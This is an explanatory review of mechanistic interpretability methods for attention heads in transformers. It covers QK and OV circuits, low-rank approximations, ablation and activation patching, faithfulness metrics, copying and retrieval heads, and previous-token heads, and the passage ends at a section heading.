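# How Faithfully Approximate Circuit Descriptions Explain Attention Heads in Transformers

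## What an attention head computes and how a simplified account of it is tested

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Almost all large language models are transformers. Their attention heads are the parts that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still often study, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

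Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often describe a head in a short phrase, such as "it copies the token it attends to" or "it looks one token back". A head in GPT-2 Small contains close to 200,000 learned numbers, so such a phrase leaves nearly everything out, and researchers have to measure whether the omissions matter. They usually use the term faithfulness for how closely a simplified account reproduces the model's behaviour when it replaces the real computation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any interpretation is an approximation that will miss some of what the network does.

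### From tokens to logits

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small), and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. A stack of layers then works on the stream. Each layer holds several attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that handles one position at a time. A head or an MLP reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector:

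new vector = old vector + sum of head outputs + MLP output

After the last layer, the vector at each position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added. The model multiplies this final vector by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the factor e³ cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, which is why researchers often report the difference between two of them.

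### One head in two matrices

Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The head computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, from the residual vector x_i at the current position. It also computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j, from the residual vector x_j at each position j it can attend to. In GPT-2 and similar models, these are the current position and those before it. The score for position j is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of their dimension. A softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights, then multiplies the result by W_O to return it to the dimension of the residual stream.

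A group at the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. Leaving aside the division, which one can fold into the weights, the whole head comes down to two lines:

score_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes about the positions it attends to. (In much of the literature, "circuit" also means a set of heads and MLPs that together perform a task.) If a head puts weight 0.9 on "Paris" and 0.1 on "the", it adds 0.9 times W_OV x_Paris plus 0.1 times W_OV x_the to the stream. W_OV is the same for every position and every text, while the attention weights and the incoming vectors change.

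This split lets researchers study the two halves separately. Multiplying the OV circuit by the token embedding W_E on one side and the unembedding W_U on the other gives W_U W_OV W_E, a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry shows how much full attention to one token changes an output token's logit, counting only the direct path from the embedding through this head to the output. In a copying operator, the diagonal entries are large and positive because attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues used the matrix's eigenvalues as a quick test for copying.

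### What "low-rank" does and does not claim

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. In GPT-2 Small, each head's W_OV is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head writes passes through a value vector of only 64 numbers. The rank of W_QK is also at most 64, because each attention score depends on the two residual vectors only through a query and a key of 64 numbers each. Elhage and colleagues label both matrices "low-rank" for this reason. They give 64 or 128 as common head sizes, and say the head size is typically between 1/10 and 1/100 of the size of the residual stream.

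This bound comes from the shapes of the weight matrices, so it holds for a head with random weights as well as a trained one and is not evidence about what a head has learned. Calling a head's *function* low-rank requires a much stronger claim that could be false, for example that three of the 64 available directions are enough to reproduce where the head attends.

The standard tool for finding such directions is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries, which is a natural measure of the matrix's size. Keeping only the k strongest pieces provably gives the closest matrix of rank k by that measure, which is why people describe a low-rank approximation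 as "capturing 99%" of something. Researchers can also apply SVD to a collection of recorded vectors, such as the keys and queries a head produces on a thousand sentences, but the result then depends on the sentences too.

### Exact rewritings and approximations

The two-line form above discards nothing. It is the same computation in a different notation, and the only thing to check about it is the algebra. Another exact rewriting is what Elhage and colleagues call freezing the attention patterns. One runs the model on a text and records every head's pattern, then runs it again on the same text with the recorded patterns forced into place. The output is identical. But in a model that has attention heads and no MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the softmax over scores was the only nonlinear step. With one layer, the logits at position i become

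W_U W_E t_i + (for each head) Σ_j A_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j

where t is a vector that is 1 for the token in question and 0 for all others. The equality has some fine print. Elhage and colleagues leave out biases, which one can fold into the weights, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer reads it. Most of layer normalisation folds into the weights as well, but the rescaling factor differs from vector to vector. And the frozen pattern belongs to the text on which it was recorded. Change a word, keep the old pattern, and the result is now the output of an intervention on the model, which may differ from what the model would really do.

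Exact rewritings are no shorter than the original. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expanded OV table of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there is too much for anyone to keep in mind. Reducing such an account to a sentence requires leaving out information, so the result is an approximation.

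An attention head can be simplified in many ways. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tried several on the same head. They projected its keys and queries onto a few singular directions. They also grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. Finally, they replaced the soft attention pattern with a one-hot pattern, which gives the highest-scoring position weight 1 and all others 0. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, have a language model write a short Python program that computes the attention pattern from the text instead of from queries and keys.

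### Two ways for a close approximation to fail

An approximation can be close to the original by one measure and useless by another. Two small invented heads are enough to show how.

Suppose a head's OV matrix is diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The first input coordinate is always 1, and the second is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The head's output is then (10, 1) or (10, −1), and a later part of the model reads the answer from the second coordinate. The squared size of the matrix is 100 + 1 = 101. The best rank-one approximation, diag(10, 0), keeps 100/101 of that, or 99%, but its output is always (10, 0), so it loses all the information about the answer. The approximation diag(0, 1) is far worse by squared size, keeping only 1%, yet it preserves all of that information.

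Subtracting the average first would fix this particular example, because the large coordinate never varies and all the remaining variation lies in the second coordinate. It would not help if the first coordinate were +1 or −1 at random, independently of the answer. The first coordinate would then account for 99% of the variance and still contribute nothing to the decision. Friedman and colleagues note that much interpretability work assumes that the directions capturing most of the variance also capture the details that matter for the computation. SVD does not guarantee this, because it ranks directions by size without using any information about what later layers do with them.

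As a second example, on the QK side, suppose a head has two keys with scores 5 and 3. The softmax gives the first a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), which is 0.88. If a simplified QK circuit gets the first score right but overestimates the second by 2.5, the scores become 5 and 5.5. The first key's weight falls to 0.38, and the head mostly attends to the wrong position. With original scores of 9 and 1, the same error lowers the first key's weight only from 0.9997 to 0.996. In either case, an error that raised both scores by 2.5 would leave the weights unchanged.

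The size of an error in the scores is a poor guide to its effect on attention. The effect depends on how large the error is relative to the gap between the highest scores, and on whether it shifts those scores by different amounts. A crude approximation can be good enough on text where the head attends very sharply, but may fail on text where two positions have nearly equal scores. If such text is rare, an average over many texts can hide the failure.

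### Ablation

Closeness between matrices is weak evidence for an account of a head, so researchers test the account by intervening on the running model. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they overwrite part of the computation and see what changes. If overwriting a head's output ruins the model's performance on a task, the head played some part in that task.

The result depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. This is easy to do, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. In the first example above, later layers may well depend on the constant 10, and a zero there would be unlike any input they received in training. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other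 text.

Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of texts, while zero ablation also deletes what is constant. Their example is a tiny hand-built transformer in which the only useful information one connection carries is the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same in every text, so resampling the connection does no damage and it seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the positional information and breaks the model. Both results are valid, because working out positions is part of the task under study in the zero ablation but background in the resample ablation.

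Resampling is also noisy, because the replacement text is chosen at random. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. On average, these reduced the ablated layer's contribution to the top token's logit to about zero, but the effects of individual replacements varied a lot.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more selective relative of ablation, and many authors use the name interchangeably with resample ablation. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model:

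1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the internal activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

If the third run outputs "Paris" but the second did not, the patched component carries information important for the answer. Repeating step 3 for every head shows which heads matter.

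The components that such a map shows depend on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate components that deal with the politician's identity. It will not show components that register that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts. Another method uses no second prompt and instead adds random noise to the vectors of a prompt's key tokens. Zhang and Nanda advise against this. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and in one experiment on factual recall, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping tokens did.

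The direction of patching matters too. The three steps above put clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, and test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether a component is necessary. To show that the two tests can disagree, they imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron then responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because the neuron needs both words and "Peace" is still missing. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, denoising either one helps, but noising either one appears harmless because the other still does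 the job.

### Direct and total effects

Because one component can compensate for another, there is more than one way to measure how much a head matters. McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, borrow two definitions from the theory of causal inference. The total effect of changing a head's output is the change in the logit when all downstream components can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the logit when all other components are held at their original values. The indirect effect is the part that passes through later heads and MLPs.

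Direct effects are cheap to compute. Because the final vector is a sum, replacing a head's output a with some other vector ã changes the logits directly by

W_U (ã − a) / σ

where σ is the scale of the final normalisation, held fixed (a constant gain on each coordinate folds into W_U). No second run of the model is necessary. A total effect requires an actual ablation and a fresh run of every later layer. There is a related method, path patching, that lets a change reach only one chosen later component, and so separates the routes by which a head exerts its influence.

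In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer did less harm than its direct effect implies, for most prompts and layers. This is unexpected because ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also break later components. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top token's logit, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A toy example shows how this can happen. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is normally equal to u, and f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. Setting x to zero has a direct effect of −u but a total effect of zero, because f rises from 0 to u.

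This self-repair makes tests of simplified accounts harder to interpret. If an account of a head is wrong and later layers make up for part of the error, a test on the model's final output will understate the error. McGrath and colleagues measured whole attention layers on prompts about facts, so their 70% figure may not apply to any particular head.

### Putting the account in the head's place

Ablation shows that a head matters. It does not show that a description of the head is right. For that, the most direct test is to turn the description into something that runs, put it where the head was, and compare the altered model with the original. Friedman and colleagues did this with their projected, clustered and one-hot versions. Hayes and colleagues did it with programs: they overwrote a head's attention matrix with the program's output during the run and measured how much worse the model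 became at predicting text. (A stricter relative of this test, causal scrubbing, resamples everything that a hypothesis declares irrelevant.)

A replacement test checks only the half of the head it replaces. If a program supplies the attention pattern and the real OV circuit stays in place, good results confirm an account of where the head attends, but not of what it writes. Keeping the real pattern and replacing W_OV with a perfect copying matrix tests only the account of what the head writes.

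The comparison then needs a number. For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, the common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda normalise it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full restoration:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Head outputs add up in the residual stream, so a head contributes to a logit difference almost linearly. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. A patch that merely damages a confidently wrong model will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

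For ordinary text there is no designated wrong answer, and researchers use the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. (Perplexity, another common figure, is e raised to the average loss, so a rise of 0.1 in loss is a rise of about 10.5% in perplexity.) Loss recovered is the share of the damage done by an ablation that the simplified account undoes:

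(L_ablated − L_simplified) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0, ablating the head raises it to 3.4, and the simplified head brings it back to 3.1. Loss recovered is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If a more destructive ablation had raised the loss to 4.0, the same simplified head would score 90%. The score means little unless the ablation is specified, and Miller and colleagues found scores of this kind to be highly sensitive to that choice. The head with OV matrix diag(10, 1) is an extreme case. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, its average output is (10, 0), which is exactly what the 99% approximation produces, so the approximation recovers nothing relative to mean ablation. It might do very well relative to zero ablation if later layers need the constant 10. Heads that hardly matter are also difficult to test this way, because ablating them barely changes the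 loss, so the denominator is close to zero and almost any replacement will leave the model working.

The measures so far look at one or two tokens. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the change. For an original distribution P and a new one Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

which is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows with any departure, in whichever direction. An account that makes the model *better* at the task than it really is will raise a logit difference and can push the recovered share above 100%. Its KL divergence will be above zero, which is the right verdict if the aim is to describe the model one has. The price, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that KL divergence also picks up plenty of variation that is of no interest to the question at hand.

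Attention patterns are probability distributions as well, so one can compare them in the same way. KL divergence is awkward here. It gives a different number when P and Q change places, and it is infinite if Q gives zero weight to a position where P does not, which a one-hot pattern always does unless the original was one-hot too. Friedman and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It takes the midpoint M between the two distributions and averages the KL divergence of each from it:

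JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and, with logarithms to base 2, lies between 0 and 1. For the head with scores 5 and 3, where the error moved the first key's weight from 0.88 to 0.38, it is 0.21. For the head with scores 9 and 1, it is about 0.001.

The divergence between attention patterns measures an intermediate step in computing the model's output. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads often attend to a default position when nothing in the text matches what they respond to, and that the value vector there is small. An approximation that shifts attention among such positions can score badly on Jensen-Shannon divergence while barely changing the head's output. For this reason, Friedman and colleagues also count how often the original and simplified models make the same final prediction. They take both measurements on several sets of inputs,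 including kinds absent from the model's training data, because an approximation fitted to one collection of texts may not match the model on another.

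## Copying heads in one-layer models

A head is easiest to describe briefly in a one-layer, attention-only model. With the attention patterns frozen, the model's logits are an exact sum of entries from W_U W_E and from each head's expanded OV table. Elhage and colleagues trained such models, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, and tried to work out what each head does from the weights.

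"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a one-layer attention-only transformer as a bigram model plus several skip-trigram models. The bigram part predicts the next token from the current one alone, as when "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. A skip-trigram involves three tokens: one earlier in the text (the source), the current token (the destination), and a candidate for the next token (the out token).

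### Reading skip-trigrams off the weights

Each head has two tables, the expanded OV table and a matching QK table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, which contains an attention score for every pair of destination and source tokens. To find skip-trigrams without running the model on any text, Elhage and colleagues fix a source token and look up its largest entries in both tables. For instance, the source "Israel" goes with the destination "K" and the out token "nes", which together form the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

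The tables are cleaner in these models than they would be in GPT-2 for two reasons. Positional information enters only the queries and keys, so the OV table is the same at every position. The single attention layer also reads the token embeddings directly, so one can apply its layer normalisation to every embedding in advance.

Most of the heads use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the logits of those same tokens. Some heads also copy a word when its source and output tokens differ. For example, the tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it, as after an opening quotation mark. When the current token is "R", these heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

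### The eigenvalue score

Elhage and colleagues summarized the table of 2.5 billion entries using the eigenvalues of M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector of M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted mixture of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture. For example, an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones. Attending to either group then raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other.

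The copying score of a head is

Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, so its score is near 0. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still add to the denominator. The score takes little computation because M, whose rank is at most 64, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

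By this score, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model are copying heads. Elhage and colleagues say this agrees with their inspection of the tables. Both kinds of evidence come from the weights, and neither measures how well the model would predict text if those ten heads only copied.

### A matrix that passes the test and lowers its own token

Elhage and colleagues call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this. Let the columns be source tokens and the rows out tokens:

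M = [[−1, 2], [−3, 4]]

The trace (the sum of the diagonal) is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are the roots of λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0, which are 1 and 2. The copying score is 1, the highest possible. Yet the first column is (−1, −3), so full attention to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (2, 3), point in nearly the same direction. The first token is the vector (1, 0), which equals 3 × (1, 1) − (2, 3). M leaves (1, 1) unchanged and doubles (2, 3), so it maps the first token to 3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (2, 3) = (−1, −3). If the eigenvectors were at right angles, as they are for a symmetric matrix, positive eigenvalues would rule out a negative entry on the diagonal.

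Elhage and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is to look at the diagonal of M directly. The other is to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least ranks among the top few in its own column. On small matrices the three tests easily disagree:

| M | Eigenvalues | Copying score | Diagonal | Tokens ranked first in their own column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
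| [[−1, 2], [−3, 4]] | 1, 2 | 1 | −1, 4 | 2 of 2 |
| [[1, 2], [2, 1]] | 3, −1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0 of 2 |
| [[10, 0], [0, −1]] | 10, −1 | 0.82 | 10, −1 | 1 of 2 |

The second matrix has a positive diagonal, but each token raises the other's logit more than its own. If the two tokens start out equally likely, attending to either one reduces that token's probability from 50% to 27%.

The first matrix does well on rank even though it is a counterexample, because only differences between logits affect probabilities. Adding 3 to the first column and subtracting 2 from the second changes no prediction, and it turns M into [[2, 0], [0, 2]], a perfect copier. In a two-token vocabulary, attending to the first token raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The counterexample matters only when there are other tokens. With a third token whose logit stays at zero, attending to the first token lowers the first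 token's probability from 33% to 26%. So adding a constant to a whole column can change the eigenvalues and the diagonal without affecting the output, but it never changes the ranks within that column.

The trace links the tests because it equals both the sum of the diagonal entries and the sum of the eigenvalues. A positive copying score therefore guarantees that the average diagonal entry is positive, which Elhage and colleagues call "copying on average". As the third matrix shows, this average can be a poor guide to a particular token. In a real model, it covers some 50,000 tokens and gives a rare fragment as much weight as "the". It also leaves out the QK circuit, so tokens the head never attends to count as much as any others.

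It is also not entirely clear what the tests should detect. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Eigenvalues can reveal this kind of copying even when no single token strongly raises its own logit.

### Skip-trigram bugs

Suppose a head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The destination token ("in" or "at") affects only how much the head attends to "keep". What the head then writes depends on "keep" alone. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, a function of three tokens has to take the form

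f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

where a is the source, b the destination and c the out token. Say full attention to "keep" raises "mind" by 4 and "bay" by 3, and the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at". After "in", the head raises "mind" by 2 and "bay" by 1.5. After "at", it raises "mind" by 1.6 and "bay" by 1.2. It therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and favours "mind" over "bay" in both places.

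Elhage and colleagues call these side effects bugs and report that they are very common in the expanded weights. The bugs support the skip-trigram account, because it predicts particular mistakes that would be hard to explain from the model's output alone. But these are mistakes of one head, and another head could compensate for them, or the bigram table could make "bay" less likely after "in". Elhage and colleagues leave open how much the bugs increase the model's loss.

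### Competition for attention

The entries of the expanded OV table apply when a head attends fully to the source token, but the attention that token gets depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but it matters more than that suggests, because it lets a one-layer model compute things that no sum of independent skip-trigrams can.

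In an invented language, every text is "red" or "blue", then "up" or "down", then "=". The next token is "yes" after "red up =" and "blue down =", and "no" after the other two combinations. Because the destination is always "=", a sum of skip-trigrams can only calculate the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" by adding one number for the first word, one for the second and a constant. This total has to be positive for "red up" and "blue down" and negative for "red down" and "blue up". But together the two positive totals contain the same terms as the two negative ones, so both pairs must have the same sum, which is impossible.

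Two attention heads can solve the problem. The first gives "blue" a score of 20, "up" and "down" a score of 0, and everything else −20. Its OV circuit writes nothing for "blue", "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". When the text begins with "red", the head attends to the second word and writes the right answer. When it begins with "blue", nearly all the attention goes to "blue" and the head writes nothing. The second head works the same way, but with "red" and "blue" swapped and "yes" and "no" swapped.

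A list of this head's skip-trigrams would not include "blue", because attending to it raises no token. Its only effect is to switch off the other entries. A head in a real language model could do the same, for example by attending strongly to the keyword "def" and writing nothing, so that associations suited to news articles have no influence in Python code. No single entry of either table would reveal this, and finding it would also require knowing which tokens tend to occur together.

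Defenders of the skip-trigram account reply that it never required the skip-trigrams within a head to be independent. Each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others, but the skip-trigrams within a head compete for its attention, and the QK table contains all the scores needed to work out the result. Defenders also see an advantage in keeping the full table, because a shorter list of which tokens displace which in ordinary text might mislead on unusual text, where the scores would still give the correct attention pattern.

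Both replies are sound as a defence of the complete tables, but they give less support for picking out the largest entries and treating each one as a rule. QK entries are hard even to compare because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, scores for different destination tokens are not on a common scale. Adding the same amount to every score for one destination does not change the attention pattern, so a score of 8 may dominate for one destination token and be ordinary for another.

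### Large weights that do nothing useful

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested whether the largest entries are the ones that matter. Their model has one layer with four heads and an MLP, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They expanded it into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, MLP features and logits, including the QK and OV tables of each head. They measured a weight's effectiveness by estimating the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, and its helpfulness by the average rise in loss when they ablated it.

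For the token "IN", the largest entry in the bigram table raises the score of "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so the entry can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective entries for "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. Turner and colleagues attribute such entries to compression. The bigram table has 4,096 rows and columns but passes through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so training cannot set its entries independently. The OV tables pass through only 64 dimensions.

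Overall, effectiveness was a much better guide than size to which weights could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% of all the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing weights by size raised the loss far more, including within the OV tables. For an MLP feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were also helpful, so size was not always misleading.

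This supports part of the original programme, since most of a giant table can be removed without much loss, but what remains is still far too big to read. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Keeping only those whose benefit is statistically clear still leaves tens of millions of weights, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues also note that even a sparser description would leave the competition within the softmax to deal with.

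### Inferring other functions from the OV weights

Heads in larger models read residual vectors that earlier layers have altered, so a table built from raw token embeddings is no longer exact. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) examined how far the OV table could still be used to identify what a head does. They studied six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B, and 20 relations between words, such as country to capital, verb to past tense and English to Spanish.

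Elhelo and Geva's score generalises the rank test for copying. For each relation, they collected pairs of single-token words (s, t), such as France and Paris. A head's score is the share of pairs for which t is among the k tokens that s raises most. Copying is the relation in which t and s are the same. They set k to 10 for most relations and 1 for copying. In the Llama models, whose vocabulary contains more variants of each word, they used 25 and 3. Before building the table, they passed the embeddings through the first MLP, except in Llama-3.1 70B and for heads in the first layer, which come before that MLP.

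A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. Random matrices with matching statistics almost never reach this threshold. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 trained heads reached it for at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. In the other five models, no random matrix reached it.

The threshold affects what the label "copying head" means. The best general copying head in Pythia 12B scores 0.42, so for most of the test words even that head raises some other token more than the word itself. In Llama-3.1 70B the best score is 0.22. Narrower descriptions fit much better, with best scores in Pythia 12B of 0.65 for copying people's names and 0.97 for mapping countries to capitals.

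Elhelo and Geva checked the scores computed from the weights against running models. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head's output promoted at the last position. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based and output-based scores was 0.95 for copying names, 0.73 for copying in general, and 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter. Forcing the heads to attend only to the word itself raised the last-letter correlation to 0.67. In Pythia 12B, the same change raised the correlation for general copying from 0.60 to 0.89. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from where the heads attend, which the OV table does not cover.

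The other check was ablation. Elhelo and Geva zeroed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and gave the model tasks that need the relation. They compared the damage with that from zeroing equally many random heads:

| Relation (Pythia 12B) | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
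| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Copying had the smallest proportional loss of the ten relations reported for this model. Perhaps other heads copy in ways that the table misses, or later components make up for the missing heads. In most cases the ablations did much less harm to tasks based on other relations, so the selected heads are not simply important for every task. Removing a large group of heads shows that the group matters for a task, but it does not show that any one head does only what its label describes, and the scores suggest otherwise. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implement relations from more than one of the four broad categories. The method also found the name mover heads that earlier work had identified in GPT-2 Small, and assigned additional functions to all of them.

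The method describes heads using relations between single tokens, so it cannot express an idiom or a preference for a certain position. It also ignores the bias terms in the value and output steps. It finds few functions in early layers, where heads may be writing information for later layers that does not correspond to any output token. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlations for words that span several tokens were at most 0.05 lower than for single-token words.

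### Retrieval heads that do not copy

Another way to label a head is by its attention. Wenhao Wu and colleagues (2025) use a copying criterion to score retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long input. A head gains credit when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and matches the token the model then produces. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, argue that this misses heads whose OV circuit transforms what it reads. In their example, a passage connects a person named Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to a question is "Yuki". A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" while writing in the direction of "Yuki", but the copying criterion would give it no credit.

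Their alternative measures what each head contributes to the answer from each position j:

φ_j = A_ij u_yᵀ W_OV x_j

Here u_y is the row of W_U for the answer token y, so φ_j is the head's direct effect on the answer's logit from position j. The head's score is the sum of φ_j over the relevant passage, minus the contribution of an equally long stretch of average text from elsewhere in the input. A head that attends strongly to the passage but writes nothing relevant to the answer scores about zero.

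To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads by replacing their queries with an average query, which stops the heads from adjusting their attention to the current text. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the passages that answer them. Without ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the right answer. Ablating the 50 heads ranked highest by the new score lowered this to 0.000, while ablating 50 heads chosen by the copying criterion lowered it to 0.292.

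The OV circuit accounts for only part of that difference, because the new method also compares the passage with the rest of the input, which the older one does not. When Gema and colleagues kept this comparison but used attention weights in place of φ_j, ablating the top 50 heads reduced the score to 0.148, about halfway between the results for the two methods. Including the OV circuit made the method more reliable across the six models, but the attention-only version did about as well on two of them and, on Gemma-3-27B, found heads whose ablation did more damage.

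The formula also uses x_j, the actual residual vector at position j, whereas Elhelo and Geva use a token embedding. In a deep model, earlier heads may already have moved the name "Yuki" to the position of "Eiffel Tower", in which case the head would be copying what was already there. A high φ_j therefore shows that the attended *word* is a poor description of what the head passes on, but not whether this head or an earlier component made the change.

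Literal and non-literal retrieval depended on overlapping sets of heads. Ablating the heads selected on NoLiMa also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less severely, while simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed close to normal. The evidence that individual heads matter is weaker. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same on Qwen3-8B, and three on Gemma-3-12B. They therefore claim that retrieval depends on the selected heads as a group, not that each one is important by itself.

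## Previous-token heads

A previous-token head is named for where it attends, unlike a copying head, which is named for what it writes. In the simplest description, each token gives all its attention to the token before it, whatever the text, so the attention pattern has ones just below the diagonal. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself. The head makes information about what came just before each token available to later layers, and induction heads, among others, depend on this information.

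In this account, the attention pattern does not depend on the words. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) defines a head as positional if its attention pattern stays the same when the tokens are shuffled, and symbolic if the attention moves with the tokens. A positional head needs information about position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that a head without it cannot reliably attend to the previous token. Their proof uses repeated tokens, which have identical keys and so receive identical scores.

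### From distance to score

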